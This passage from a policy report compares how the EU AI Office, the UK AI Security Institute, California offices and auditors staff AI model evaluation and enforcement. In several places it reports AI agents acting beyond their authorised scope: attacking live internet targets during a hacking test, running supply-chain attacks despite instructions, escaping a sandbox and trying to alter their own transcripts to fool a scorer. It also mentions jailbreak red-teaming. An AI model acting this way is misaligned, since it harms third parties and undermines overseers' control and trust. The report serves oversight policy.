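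Outside experts can also save time, but only if the Commission has already signed a contract or drawn up a list. FAR.AI announced its selection on 2 February 2026, more than five months after the deadline for bids, which is no faster than hiring someone. Once either is in place, the Office can order an evaluation from a team that already has a working test. SecureBio, for example, has a virology test, and a newly hired biologist might need a year to produce something comparable.

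An outside evaluator's findings may also be more convincing. When the Commission investigates a company, runs the test and decides the fine, the company can say that the investigators found what they wanted to find. That accusation is harder to make against an expert with no stake in the outcome.

Finding such experts is difficult because the field is small and its organisations have several roles. SecureBio has tested a company's unreleased model. SaferAI has campaigned for strict enforcement of the Act and now helps develop the risk models that enforcement may use. Technopolis helped the AI Office prepare the Code of Practice and is now designing a "technical compliance toolkit". A provider's lawyers will easily find these connections, although none of them shows bias and the Commission could hardly exclude everyone who has worked with a company or taken a public position.

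The most awkward case would be an organisation that tested a model for its provider and then, months later, for the Commission, because it would in effect be reviewing its own work. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) shows that in June 2026 the AI Office was still collecting views on how independent and qualified the evaluators hired by providers should be. That exercise expressly excluded the panel and the Commission's own experts, although many of the same organisations are likely to want both kinds of work.

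The known contracts last about three years and the Office's contract agents can stay for up to six, so neither arrangement gives the Commission a permanent team. Continuity is therefore a weaker objection to outside contractors than it first appears. But the Commission is likely to lose more knowledge when a contract ends than when an employee leaves. A departing employee has usually worked beside colleagues who know why a test uses one threshold and not another. When a contract ends, the Commission keeps the test but loses much of that knowledge. It will need that knowledge as models improve, because someone will have to make the test harder while keeping old and new scores comparable.

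The most serious problem is that a buyer who does not understand the work cannot judge its quality. One contractor might offer 300 multiple-choice questions on virology for €80,000, while another offers a €400,000 trial in which 60 people plan laboratory work with or without a model. The questions are cheap to repeat for every new model but test only its knowledge of virology. The trial comes closer to measuring the real danger but is too expensive to repeat for every release. An official who cannot explain this trade-off will probably choose on price or reputation.

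The official also has to judge the result. If the contractor reports that the model gave people no significant help, someone inside the Office should ask how large an effect the trial could have missed and whether the participants had learned to use the model well. The contractor has little reason to emphasize either point, especially if it hopes for another order.

The tender asks contractors to develop thresholds together with the AI Office. Whether a model doubles a beginner's chance of making a toxin is a scientific question, but judging that increase unacceptable is a decision about public safety, which the Commission itself has to defend. Officials who can't challenge the contractors' science may end up accepting their judgement of what is unacceptable too.

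The European Commission seems to intend to keep some evaluation work in-house, since it also wants the technology specialists it is recruiting to build evaluation tools. If money runs short, the AI Office could reasonably leave the laboratory studies and the rarest specialisms to contractors. It should still employ at least one person for each of the five risk fields who could have designed the contractor's test.

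## The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) employs many of the specialists that the AI Office is short of, but it has no enforcement powers. It is a research organisation inside the British government's science department, and it tests unreleased models only when their developers agree.

Its remit is narrower than the AI Office's. In February 2025 the government renamed it from the AI Safety Institute. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* set out a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. Copyright also appears to fall outside this remit, and AISI has no role in enforcing it. Its researchers do study training data, but for safety reasons. In October 2026, for example, they assessed whether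 filtering the training data of protein models makes them harder to misuse.

### Staff and budget

AISI told Transformer in August 2025 that it employed around 250 people, about 90 of them (36%) technical. This seems to be the latest published total. By July 2026 AISI had more than 100 technical staff, which would be at least 40% if the total had not changed. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report published in The Indian Express in May 2026, gives a figure of "roughly 100 employees", which probably counts only technical staff. Even on that count, AISI has nearly three times as many people as the AI Office's whole safety unit.

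The other staff work on policy, operations and strategy, and some came from the prime minister's office or the national security community. They make the testing possible by negotiating access with each developer and arranging vetting, contracts and computing power.

AISI puts its funding at £66 million a year. It also has priority access to public computing resources worth more than £1.5 billion, whereas the AI Office's plans for computing power are unclear. Mint's *AI oversight* reports that AISI received £240 million from the government in 2025. That is more than three and a half times the annual figure, so it presumably covers several years.

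The government's October 2026 Budget gave AISI an extra £120 million, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*, but the period is unclear. The money would nearly triple AISI's annual budget if spent in one year, but increase it by less than half if spread over four. The trade association techUK had asked for an increase on behalf of the technology industry, according to its *Budget Bytes*. Companies would probably be less willing to lobby for a larger team of enforcers.

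The same Budget could make recruitment harder. It gives £40 million to a new National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that a new AI Biosecurity Lab will receive £100 million. Both will probably compete with AISI for security engineers and biologists.

AISI's leadership also changed in 2026. Jade Leung, who had left OpenAI in 2023 to become AISI's chief technology officer, gave up the full-time job at the end of September for personal reasons and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Adam Beaumont, formerly of the intelligence agency GCHQ, was interim director in June, and by December Henry de Zoete was chief executive.

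### What each team tests

AISI labels many of its publications by team, and its job notices fill some of the gaps. The table combines both sources, so it may leave out teams that publish little. The fraud example has no team label, so it is matched to a team by its subject.

| Team | What it tests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber and Autonomous Systems | How far a model can carry out a cyberattack without human help | Evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 |
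| Chem-Bio | Whether AI could help people make chemical or biological weapons, and whether safeguards prevent it | Study of whether coding agents can rebuild biological AI tools from a paper, October 2026 |
| Red Team | Whether users can get round safeguards, and whether models break rules on their own | Simulations with GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
| Control | Whether monitors catch an agent that sabotages its work | Tests of monitors for coding agents, December 2025 |
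| Model Transparency | Whether evaluations and monitoring stay reliable as models become less transparent | Report on AI oversight, May 2026 |
| Human Influence | Whether models persuade or flatter people, or hide that they are AI | Benchmark on disclosing identity, June 2026 |
| Criminal misuse | How far models help with fraud, cybercrime and child sexual abuse | Framework for testing fraud and cybercrime, early 2026 |
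| Engineering | Whether agents can escape a test environment | Benchmark of sandbox escapes, March 2026 |

AISI also has a Societal Impacts team, according to *Research Engineer*, a job notice from June 2026. The criminal misuse team works with the Home Office, the British interior ministry.

These teams cover most of the risk areas in the AI Office's recruitment call. But none audits a company's compliance or prepares a legal case, because AISI has no law to enforce. No team specialises in estimating how much computing power a developer used.

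Permanent teams can repeat a test on each new generation of models. AISI's red team looks for "universal jailbreaks", which are general ways round a model's safety rules. In December 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* said the time needed to find one had risen from minutes to several hours between two generations. This suggests that safeguards are improving, although the red team still found some way past every system it tested. A regulator that hired a different contractor each time would struggle to tell whether the safeguards had improved or the new attackers were less skilled.

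### Pay and recruitment

Most offers for research posts on AISI's Misuse Red Team fall between £65,000 and £145,000, according to *Misuse Red Team*, an AISI job notice with a September 2026 deadline. The pay combines a base salary with a "technical allowance". At the top level, an allowance of £70,395 nearly doubles the base of £74,605. AISI also pays 28.97% of the base into the employee's pension, or about £21,600 at that level.

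The post is outside the government's pay framework for digital and data jobs. AISI justifies this by saying the work requires deep expertise in frontier AI. The European Commission could consider the allowance, since it raises engineers' pay without raising everyone else's, but the Commission would probably have to change the EU's staff rules first.

AISI's top salary is worth roughly $193,000, at about $1.33 to the pound. That is over 75% more than the highest base pay Gardhouse and colleagues found for senior technical staff at the AI Office, but EU staff pay little tax, so the difference in take-home pay is much smaller. AISI's top salary is still lower than METR's lowest salary for research engineers, and far lower than what the big AI companies pay.

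AISI has to attract people in other ways. Its job notice advertises early access to frontier models, freedom from product deadlines and opportunities to publish. Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American who helps lead the Misuse Red Team, chose AISI over a technology job in San Francisco after studying at Harvard. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, came from Google DeepMind. A regulator would find it harder to let researchers publish as freely, because its test results may be confidential evidence in a case.

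Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, told Transformer that the institute was meant to work like "great startups within government". It can hire people of almost any nationality for many technical roles. It also runs its own selection process, which can include a research interview, a technical assessment and a final interview with senior leaders. But it is still part of the civil service, and new staff need a criminal record check and basic security clearance. AISI also strongly prefers people who are eligible for a further counter-terrorism check. That preference may put some foreign candidates at a disadvantage.

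The notice calls for hands-on research with language models and a publication record, but does not mention experience of law, auditing or investigations. Anyone who moves from AISI to Brussels, as Friederike Grosse-Holz did when the AI Office's safety unit was new, may have to learn those parts of the work there. The nationality rules make it easier to move from Brussels to AISI, as at least two of the Office's staff did in 2025.

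### From access to publication: GPT-6 Astra

In July 2026, before it published its evaluation of GPT-6 Astra, AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with several models. AISI disclosed in an incident report that in 10 of those runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet. It contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. According to OpenAI, the agents had been told which networks they could attack but not how they could use the internet, and AISI thinks this may have contributed to the incident. AISI's *Frontier Research Engineer, Security* shows that it was already recruiting security engineers that month. An AI Office that runs its own tests will face the same danger.

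AISI's Red Team ran the Astra evaluation in a simulation that could not reach live systems. The team wanted to know whether the model would attack targets outside the scope of its task, as agents had done in earlier incidents. OpenAI gave AISI access before the public release, and the tests ran without the classifiers that normally block hacking.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra did so more often than two older OpenAI models. When the model asked for permission, it received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. In an enforcement case, OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the testers had allowed the attack. But Astra still occasionally crossed the limits after the testers rewrote the instructions to make them explicit, which makes the result harder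 to dismiss.

AISI named the model's possible awareness of the simulation as the main limitation. It thought similar behaviour was possible outside a simulation, and that sandboxing and monitoring might be needed in addition to OpenAI's usual safeguards.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that the model stayed within its authorised scope better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI's findings, published 25 days after the release, appear to contradict this. Both may be correct, since OpenAI and AISI tested different situations. A more capable model may also complete attacks that a weaker one would start and abandon, so a higher rate of completed attacks does not prove that Astra is more willing to break rules. A reviewer would also want to see how often each model attempted an attack.

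AISI can only ask OpenAI for the data behind its claim, whereas the AI Office could send a formal request. AISI normally shares its red team's findings with developers, British officials and other governments, who decide what to do with them. It had no power to delay Astra's release, whatever it found.

### What voluntary access gains

Voluntary access can be fast. In April 2026, AISI published its findings on Claude Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model. The AI Office would have struggled to match that speed with its formal powers because of the steps it must complete before an evaluation.

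Developers can also use the results immediately. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes joint tests of its safeguards against biological misuse and quick exchanges to fix the weaknesses found. Davies said that companies try to fix what his team finds and then report back. Engineers are probably more willing to show an unfinished safeguard to someone who cannot fine their employer. But both accounts come from people involved in the arrangement, and neither shows how many weaknesses the companies left unfixed.

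AISI's findings can be useful even if the developer doesn't act on them. On 1 December 2026 it reported that two OpenAI models, with their safeguards disabled, had taken control of a well-protected simulated company network. The security company SpecterOps helped build the network, and the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cybersecurity authority, helped review its design. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the Centre then advised British organisations to reassess their defences. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had expected the network to withstand every model released that year.

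AISI also published the test's flaws, including a router fault that gave the models a better starting position than intended. If a team with more than 100 technical staff can make such a mistake, a smaller regulator should expect to make similar mistakes and leave time to look for them.

### When access fails

AISI's weakness became visible in September 2026. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quoted a letter in which AISI wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. Politico, citing anonymous sources, reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them.

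On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said that AISI was testing the latest generation of models. He named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. He said he was "very confident" about future access, but acknowledged that a country relying on other people's technology cannot assume such access will be permanent.

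AISI can test some models without the developer's permission. In July, AISI and its American counterpart assessed Kimi K3, whose weights are public. AISI can also test a commercial product after release, but usually with the safeguards on. If a developer refuses access, AISI cannot test an unreleased model without its safeguards, which is the most useful kind of test for preventing harm.

A partial refusal can be harder for the public to notice. A developer might offer three days for testing instead of three weeks, or an early checkpoint instead of the final model. AISI can describe such limits when it publishes, but if it publishes nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether the developer refused, the test is unfinished or the results are confidential.

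Depending on developers' goodwill could also make AISI reluctant to criticise them. The Astra case is some evidence against this, because AISI published an unflattering result in September and still tested OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra by December. However, one case cannot show how AISI would treat a company already thinking of withdrawing.

### Proposals for legal powers

The British government said in October 2026 that it was "examining stronger legal protections" against AI risks, according to WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). This could mean a right to test models before release, new criminal offences or something else. Taylor's *The UK's AI Security Institute* (2026) describes AISI as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow.

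A British right to test would have the same weakness as the Commission's. If the American government told a company to refuse, Britain could keep the model off its market but still would not know what the model could do.

Legal powers would also change AISI's work. It would need lawyers, formal records of its tests and limits on what researchers could publish, and developers might become more guarded. The government could avoid some of this by giving the powers to a separate regulator, which would order access and leave the testing to AISI. That regulator would still need some technical staff of its own, as the Commission does when it hires contractors.

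## American state regulators and federal testers

No American body combines testing with enforcement as the AI Office does. State laws require developers to report and let state lawyers sue them. The main federal evaluators test models by agreement with the developers. Private auditors will probably do much of the technical checking.

### Who receives reports in California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presumed systemic risk. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. Each must publish and follow a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risk. With each new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators.

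Under the law, a risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from a model giving expert-level help with weapons such as biological ones, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

Developers must report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which also prepares the state for disasters such as wildfires. These reports are confidential and due within 15 days of discovering the incident. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, developers have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which may be the police. The larger developers must also send Cal OES a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from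 using their models inside the company, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule.

The internal-use summaries could be valuable because most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI never intended to release. Whether the EU's AI Act covers such models before release is disputed, but SB 53 expressly covers risks from internal use.

The incident reports that developers submit to Cal OES can be very short. A report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use. Cal OES must review these reports, but the law does not require it to review the internal-use summaries. The law also does not give the office power to demand logs or test a model.

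Deciding whether an incident qualifies can take expertise. Two of the law's four categories require death or bodily injury, and a third requires harm from a catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face intrusion probably fits none of these three. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to elicit it, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

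That category might fit, since the agents were taking a test of hacking rather than deception and many aimed to alter their own transcripts. But a developer could reply that the agents were only trying to fool an automatic scorer, and that this did not make a catastrophe more likely. To judge that reply, an official would need the transcripts and someone able to interpret them. The developer is the first to decide whether the case is reportable, and if it decides the case is not, Cal OES may never hear of it.

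Companies submit both kinds of document through a portal at the state's cybersecurity centre, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The centre's staff should be able to understand a theft of model weights, but they are less likely to know whether a company has underestimated the danger of its model helping someone make a biological virus.

### Ten posts for SB 53

The California governor's budget for 2026–27 proposed two posts and $618,000 a year for Cal OES to carry out SB 53, according to the Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review (2026). It also proposed eight posts and $2.2 million for the state's Department of Justice, falling to $2.1 million in later years. The state's General Fund would cover both requests. The committee's later *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) recommended approving them in full, and the Assembly's *2026-27 Assembly Democratic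 Budget Plan* also accepted them.

None of these documents gives job titles, so it is unclear whether any of the ten people would be an engineer. The description of the Cal OES money mentions setting up the two reporting channels but not analysing what arrives through them. In the same budget, Cal OES requested three posts to help cities and counties plan for pets during evacuations. The low figure for SB 53 may partly reflect haste, because late amendments gave Cal OES its role and the Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review noted that cost estimates made during the bill's passage had left the office out.

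If five companies each sent four summaries a year and each summary took three days to read, two people could read them all in 60 of their combined 400 working days. But if each review took the 100 person-days assumed earlier for a Model Report, they could review only four documents a year. California has provided enough staff to receive and read the reports, but not enough to check many of them independently.

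The Department of Justice may hire outside experts for technical skills it lacks. For a campaign against illegal online gambling, it requested two lawyers, a legal secretary and money for outside consultants, and expected to use software consultants and expert witnesses. It thought this team could handle one or two cases at a time, each lasting about three years. The same approach could work for SB 53 if someone in the department recognises a technical problem early enough to call an expert.

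From 1 January 2027, a third office, the California Department of Technology, must recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions of terms such as "frontier model", and it collected public comments on this until June 2026, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. It must consider, among other factors, whether people other than the developer can verify that a model is covered. Judging this takes the same knowledge of chips and training runs that the AI Office needs to check a provider's estimate of computing power.

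### What the Attorney General can punish

Only California's Attorney General, who heads the state's Department of Justice, can sue for civil penalties under SB 53. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. The maximum under the AI Act is 3%. The Attorney General could seek several penalties at once, but a large developer would probably worry more about the publicity than the money.

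SB 53 also gives the Attorney General's experts less to measure a company against than EU regulators have under the AI Act, which requires evaluations that reflect the state of the art. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that California's law "does not prescribe any particular standards" for developers' disclosures. A company breaks the law if it fails to follow its own framework, so a framework that promises specific tests is easier to enforce than one that promises "appropriate" ones. Companies therefore have a reason to write vaguely, although the frameworks are public and critics can point out vague ones.

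The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that were reasonable in the circumstances and made in good faith. The invented company Varga stopped its published hacking tests after 50 actions, although its managers had seen the model succeed in a longer internal test. They could hardly claim good faith if they reported only the failures. But if Varga had never run the longer test, it could have published the same misleading result in good faith. The state would then have to show that relying on the short test was unreasonable, or that Varga's framework had promised better testing.

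In either case, someone would first need to notice the problem. SB 53 does not require any office to review the published reports, so outside researchers may be the most likely readers to question a 50-action limit, if it appears in the report. An employee is the best source for a hidden result. The California Legislature protected staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, who may take evidence of a serious danger or a violation to the Attorney General or a federal authority. These staff often know how the company ran its tests, and they can sue the company themselves if it retaliates.

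Companies may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must keep the full version for five years. Investigators could presumably obtain it in a lawsuit, and would then need an evaluator to judge which redacted details mattered.

### Private auditors under SB 813 and AB 1405

Two laws signed on 9 September 2026 could supply some of the missing expertise from outside the government. One of them, SB 813, creates a status, "independent verification organization", for private bodies that assess AI risks. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires the Government Operations Agency, a state department that oversees areas such as technology and procurement, to set criteria for these organizations by 1 January 2028. In *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, Sen. Jerry McNerney's office called the law the first framework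 of its kind in the country.

The Government Operations Agency will have to vet applicants seeking to evaluate AI systems. Applicants must describe their qualifications and the benchmarks and methods they propose to use, and the agency must consider whether they have enough technical expertise. It must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. These groups can help write the criteria, but an official will still have to decide whether, for example, an applicant's virology test is any good. In June the bill would still have created a state AI standards and safety commission, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The final law gives the work to an existing agency instead and appropriates no money for it.

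Developers do not have to hire a verification organization. The main legal incentive to hire one is that a company sued over harm from its model may use the audit as evidence, though the audit does not settle the case. A company might therefore pay for an audit as it would for insurance. It may pay the verifier market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result.

Even under this rule, verifiers have a commercial incentive to give clients good results. A verifier earns the same fee whether the result is good or bad, but a client unhappy with the result can hire another verifier the next year. SB 813 requires each verifier to report annually to the agency and the Legislature on its methods, funding and governance. The report need not include assessment results, so officials could approve of a verifier's methods without learning that it had never failed a client.

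The second law, AB 1405, covers a wider group of auditors. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) describes a public registry, due by 1 January 2029. After that date, nobody may sell or conduct a covered AI audit without registering. A covered audit is one that examines the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. Auditors' registration fees will fund the registry.

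To register, auditors list their certifications, submit their standard procedure and explain the basis for any claims they make about its accuracy. They must then assign people who together have the skills an audit needs, but the law does not require the agency to test those people beforehand.

AB 1405 requires the auditor's report to explain any gaps in the evidence or access the auditor received, which should make it harder to pass off a three-day look at selected files as a full inspection. The auditor must keep the supporting documents for ten years. It may not audit its own work or assign to the audit anyone who was responsible for the same subject at the client within the previous 12 months.

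The rule on auditors taking jobs with the companies they audit became weaker as the bill progressed. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with the client for 12 months after the audit. Under the final law, an individual may not seek or negotiate a job with the client while taking part in the audit, but may do so as soon as it ends. AI companies pay far more than most evaluators earn, so the prospect of a job may affect how hard an auditor is willing to press them.

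Licensed accountants can satisfy the rules on reports and independence by following their own profession's standards. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, the California Board of Accountancy investigates. The Board knows how to assess a conflict of interest, but it would probably need outside help to decide whether an accounting firm had tested a model competently.

The auditor gives its report to the company it audited, and AB 1405 does not require it to send the state a copy. The agency may investigate after someone reports a violation, and can then remove an auditor from the registry. But people outside the two firms will seldom see the report, so complaints about weak audits will mostly have to come from the auditor's own employees, whom the law protects if they complain.

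| Document | Who reads it | Who could detect a weak evaluation | Who pays for the checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published report on a new model | Anyone, but no office has to review it | Outside researchers, or an employee of the developer | Whoever chooses to check it |
| Incident report | Cal OES | Cal OES, if the incident contradicts an earlier test | Taxpayers |
| Summary of internal-use risks | Cal OES | Few people, because a summary leaves out the test settings | Taxpayers |
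| Private audit or verification | The audited company | The auditor, if it has enough access | Usually the audited company |

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It places oversight of frontier developers in a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The department already examines companies' records and enforces cybersecurity rules for financial firms. That experience should help the office check whether a developer followed its own procedures, but it will have to hire or borrow people who can judge tests of a model's biological or hacking abilities.

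Placing the office in the Department of Financial Services could also affect who pays for it. The department traditionally charges firms for the cost of supervising them, whereas California's SB 53 staff depend on the General Fund. Charging developers would let the office grow with the industry without competing for tax money.

Developers in New York have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. After 72 hours, a company may know that an agent left its sandbox but not how, so the office will need staff who can ask for the right follow-up evidence. Both states could receive reports of the same incident, and comparing them might show what the company learned in between.

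Illinois's SB 315 requires frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. California's system is voluntary, so the easiest way for a developer to avoid scrutiny there is not to hire an auditor. Illinois removes that option, which also makes the quality of auditors more important. If a developer chooses and pays its own auditor, an audit firm that finds few problems may win more work unless somebody compares its audits with those of its competitors.

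California's auditor registry will not automatically help Illinois check its own audits, because it appears to cover only audits for compliance with the California laws that each auditor lists when registering. An Illinois official could still look up an auditor's published procedure and certifications. To judge an audit's quality, the official would need to read the working papers and repeat part of the work, for example by rescoring 20 transcripts from a hacking test. One experienced evaluator could do that for several companies a year.

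### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) can test a model before its release, which the state offices cannot do. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a research agency of the Commerce Department, and was originally the American AI Safety Institute, which hired Paul Christiano. Like its British counterpart, it works through voluntary agreements with developers. It can't fine a company or order it to withdraw a model.

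CAISI's evaluators read the results of their own tests, so they are much better placed than Cal OES to notice weak elicitation. Taxpayers fund the staff, and developers give CAISI access to their models under an agreement that determines what it can see.

CAISI's lack of formal powers matters less when the White House takes an interest. In September 2026, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let the US government test new models before the British institute did. Companies may therefore find it hard to refuse CAISI, but this pressure depends on the administration's priorities.

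SB 53 allows Cal OES and the Attorney General to pass incident reports to the federal government, so a small state office could ask evaluators at CAISI whether a company's explanation of an incident was plausible. CAISI would have no duty to answer, and its agreement with the developer might prevent it from sharing what it knew.

Under SB 53, Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting rules are at least as strict as California's. A developer can then comply with the federal rules instead, even if they do not require it to send anything to California. That would spare companies from reporting twice, but it could leave the state's reviewers with fewer incidents to learn from.

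### Outside auditors and embedded evaluators

The White House Accord of September 2026 adds voluntary outside audits to this system. An auditor could check whether a developer follows its own safety procedures in all its offices, which no single state is well placed to do. However, the Accord gives no one legal power to punish a company that ignores the findings. The auditor's independence would depend on its contract, particularly on whether it could report a serious problem to anyone outside the company.

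The state laws would apply to such an auditor only in part. From 2029, it would have to register in California if it assessed controls that a company needs to comply with SB 53, but it might not have to if it examined only the Accord's commitments. The same firm could do both jobs in one visit, and a regulator reading the result would have to find out which parts the auditor had done under legal standards.

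Anthropic and OpenAI have also pledged to accept embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. These evaluators could see much more than an auditor who visits once a year. Depending on the terms, they could watch a test being designed, read a model's raw reasoning and learn about an escape before anyone writes a report on it. They could also see whether a company ran several versions of a test and published only the most reassuring one.

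The nearest precedent is the six days that Wijk and colleagues spent at OpenAI after the Hugging Face intrusion. An evaluator who had been there since May might have understood the agents' early messages in time to stop the evaluation, if the company had given that person the authority.

A regulator does not automatically learn what embedded evaluators find. The evaluators will probably sign confidentiality agreements, and SB 53 may not protect them if they break one, because it protects a "covered employee", which may not include someone who works for an outside organization. AB 1405 protects an auditor's staff when they report that the auditor has broken AB 1405, but not when they report a danger at the client. An evaluator who sees a developer hide a dangerous result might therefore have weaker legal protection than the developer's own employees. California could fix this by extending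 the employees' protection to outside evaluators.

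## Staffing in older inspection regimes

Regulators of aircraft, medical devices and company accounts decided long ago which checks to make themselves and which to leave to manufacturers or private auditors. Their experience offers some evidence about arrangements that AI regulators are beginning to try, including the private audits in new California and Illinois laws.

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine inspection regimes. Eight are American and cover aircraft, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, credit ratings, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. The ninth is the EU's supervision of large online platforms. For each, the paper records who develops the audit method, who collects the evidence and who judges it.

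They then rated each industry on factors such as the severity of possible harm, the uncertainty of the risks, the cost of checking a company's claims and the sensitivity of the information. Some of the measures are crude, such as using the number of Google News results to measure public concern and average salaries to measure how rare a skill is. They found that public bodies do more of the auditing where these risk factors are high and a few companies dominate the market, as in nuclear energy and aviation. They did not measure whether the audits worked, so their comparison describes governments' choices without showing whether those choices were good.

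### Specialists at the Food and Drug Administration

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) assesses medical devices itself. Stein and colleagues report that technical specialists make up more than 70% of its auditing teams and attribute this to the complexity of the products.

The figure is probably right, but the evidence for it is thin. One source is the careers page of the FDA's device centre, which listed only technical job categories but doesn't show how many people hold those jobs. The other is a 2019 count by the scholar Van Loo, which is firmer but measures something slightly different, the share of monitoring staff among monitors and lawyers combined. That share was 98% at the FDA, compared with 3% at the Federal Trade Commission.

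### Can generalists supervise private auditors?

Stein and colleagues also claim that a public body that only oversees private auditors can rely more on generalists, because its staff assess the auditors and their procedures rather than the technology. If so, California could staff its auditor registry with people who know how to vet a firm but have never tested a model.

The paper's own appendix gives this claim little support. The table shows the paper's estimates for eight of the nine regimes, leaving out defence contractors because no usable staffing data was found for them.

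| Regime | Audit steps in which the public body takes part | Technical share of its audit staff | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | All three | Nearly 100% | Job categories on a careers page |
| Aviation | All three | 86% | A workforce plan |
| Nuclear cybersecurity | All three | At least 50% | A statement about recruitment priorities |
| Large online platforms (EU) | All three | 20% | One recruitment notice |
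| Company accounts | Developing rules | 86% | Roles on a website |
| Power-grid cybersecurity | Developing rules | 80% | Job categories on a careers page |
| Radio devices | Developing rules | 28% | An assumption about one team and LinkedIn profiles for another |
| Credit ratings | Developing rules | 0–5% | Task descriptions in a budget document |

The two groups overlap almost completely. Accounting fits the claim least well, because private firms do the audits but most of the public staff are specialists. However, that staffing estimate covers only two people, who handle appointments and budgets for the board that regulates company auditors. It leaves out the board's own staff, who would be a much better guide to the skills needed to supervise an auditor.

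The claim is more plausible when there is an agreed way to run the test. If a laboratory measures a radio's emissions by a standard method, a generalist can check that the laboratory is accredited and followed each step. Stein and colleagues counted 405 international standards in the relevant area of telecommunications and 67 for medical devices. For advanced AI, they found 12 requests for standards still under discussion.

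The inference applies poorly to frontier AI, mainly because test standards are not settled. Two properly documented harnesses can give very different scores, as they did for GPT-6 Astra on puzzle games. A generalist could confirm that an auditor had described its harness but would probably not notice that the harness was too weak. Generalists could still check an auditor's independence, its record-keeping and whether it had the access it claimed.

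Stein and colleagues accept part of this objection. They recommend that public bodies take a direct part in tests that need deep access to a model or involve sensitive information. They think private auditors could handle company governance, most security checks and simple benchmarks. Since the Hugging Face intrusion, their confidence in ordinary security audits looks too high, because OpenAI's own agents got out and those audits mostly check for ways an outsider could break in.

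They also note that regulators in aviation, medicine and nuclear security learned from years of access to companies' information, and that this helped them write more standardised guidelines. Private auditors later took over some of the work. California and Illinois are turning to private auditors before their own officials have had those years of access.

### How many auditors?

Stein and colleagues conclude that a jurisdiction as large as the EU or the United States may need hundreds of public employees for AI audits. One of their methods takes the ratio of staff to industry revenue at other regulators and applies it to the American AI industry, whose revenue they put at $25 billion. The ratio for aviation gives 600 to 900 people, and the ratio for medical devices gives 100 to 200.

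Revenue is a poor guide to a regulator's workload. If a company sells twice as much access to the same model, an estimate based on revenue doubles, although the regulator has nothing new to test.

Their second method is more useful. They asked 11 people from AI companies, regulators, universities and non-profits how much work each part of an audit would take. Within one to three years, if the risks proved serious, judging the evaluations of one model would need 3 to 20 people for a month. At 200 working days a year, that is about 50 to 330 person-days, so the 100 days assumed earlier for reviewing a Model Report is near the low end.

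Running the tests would take far more staff time. The estimates are 10 to 100 people working for a month on each of four kinds of test: expert red teaming, elicitation of dangerous behaviour, studies of how people use the model, and studies of its effects on society. All four would take at least 670 person-days, more than twice the 300 assumed earlier. These estimates are weak evidence because they come from eleven opinions given in early 2024, but they suggest that a regulator planning to repeat many tests could easily underestimate the staff time needed.

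### The FAA and the Boeing 737 MAX

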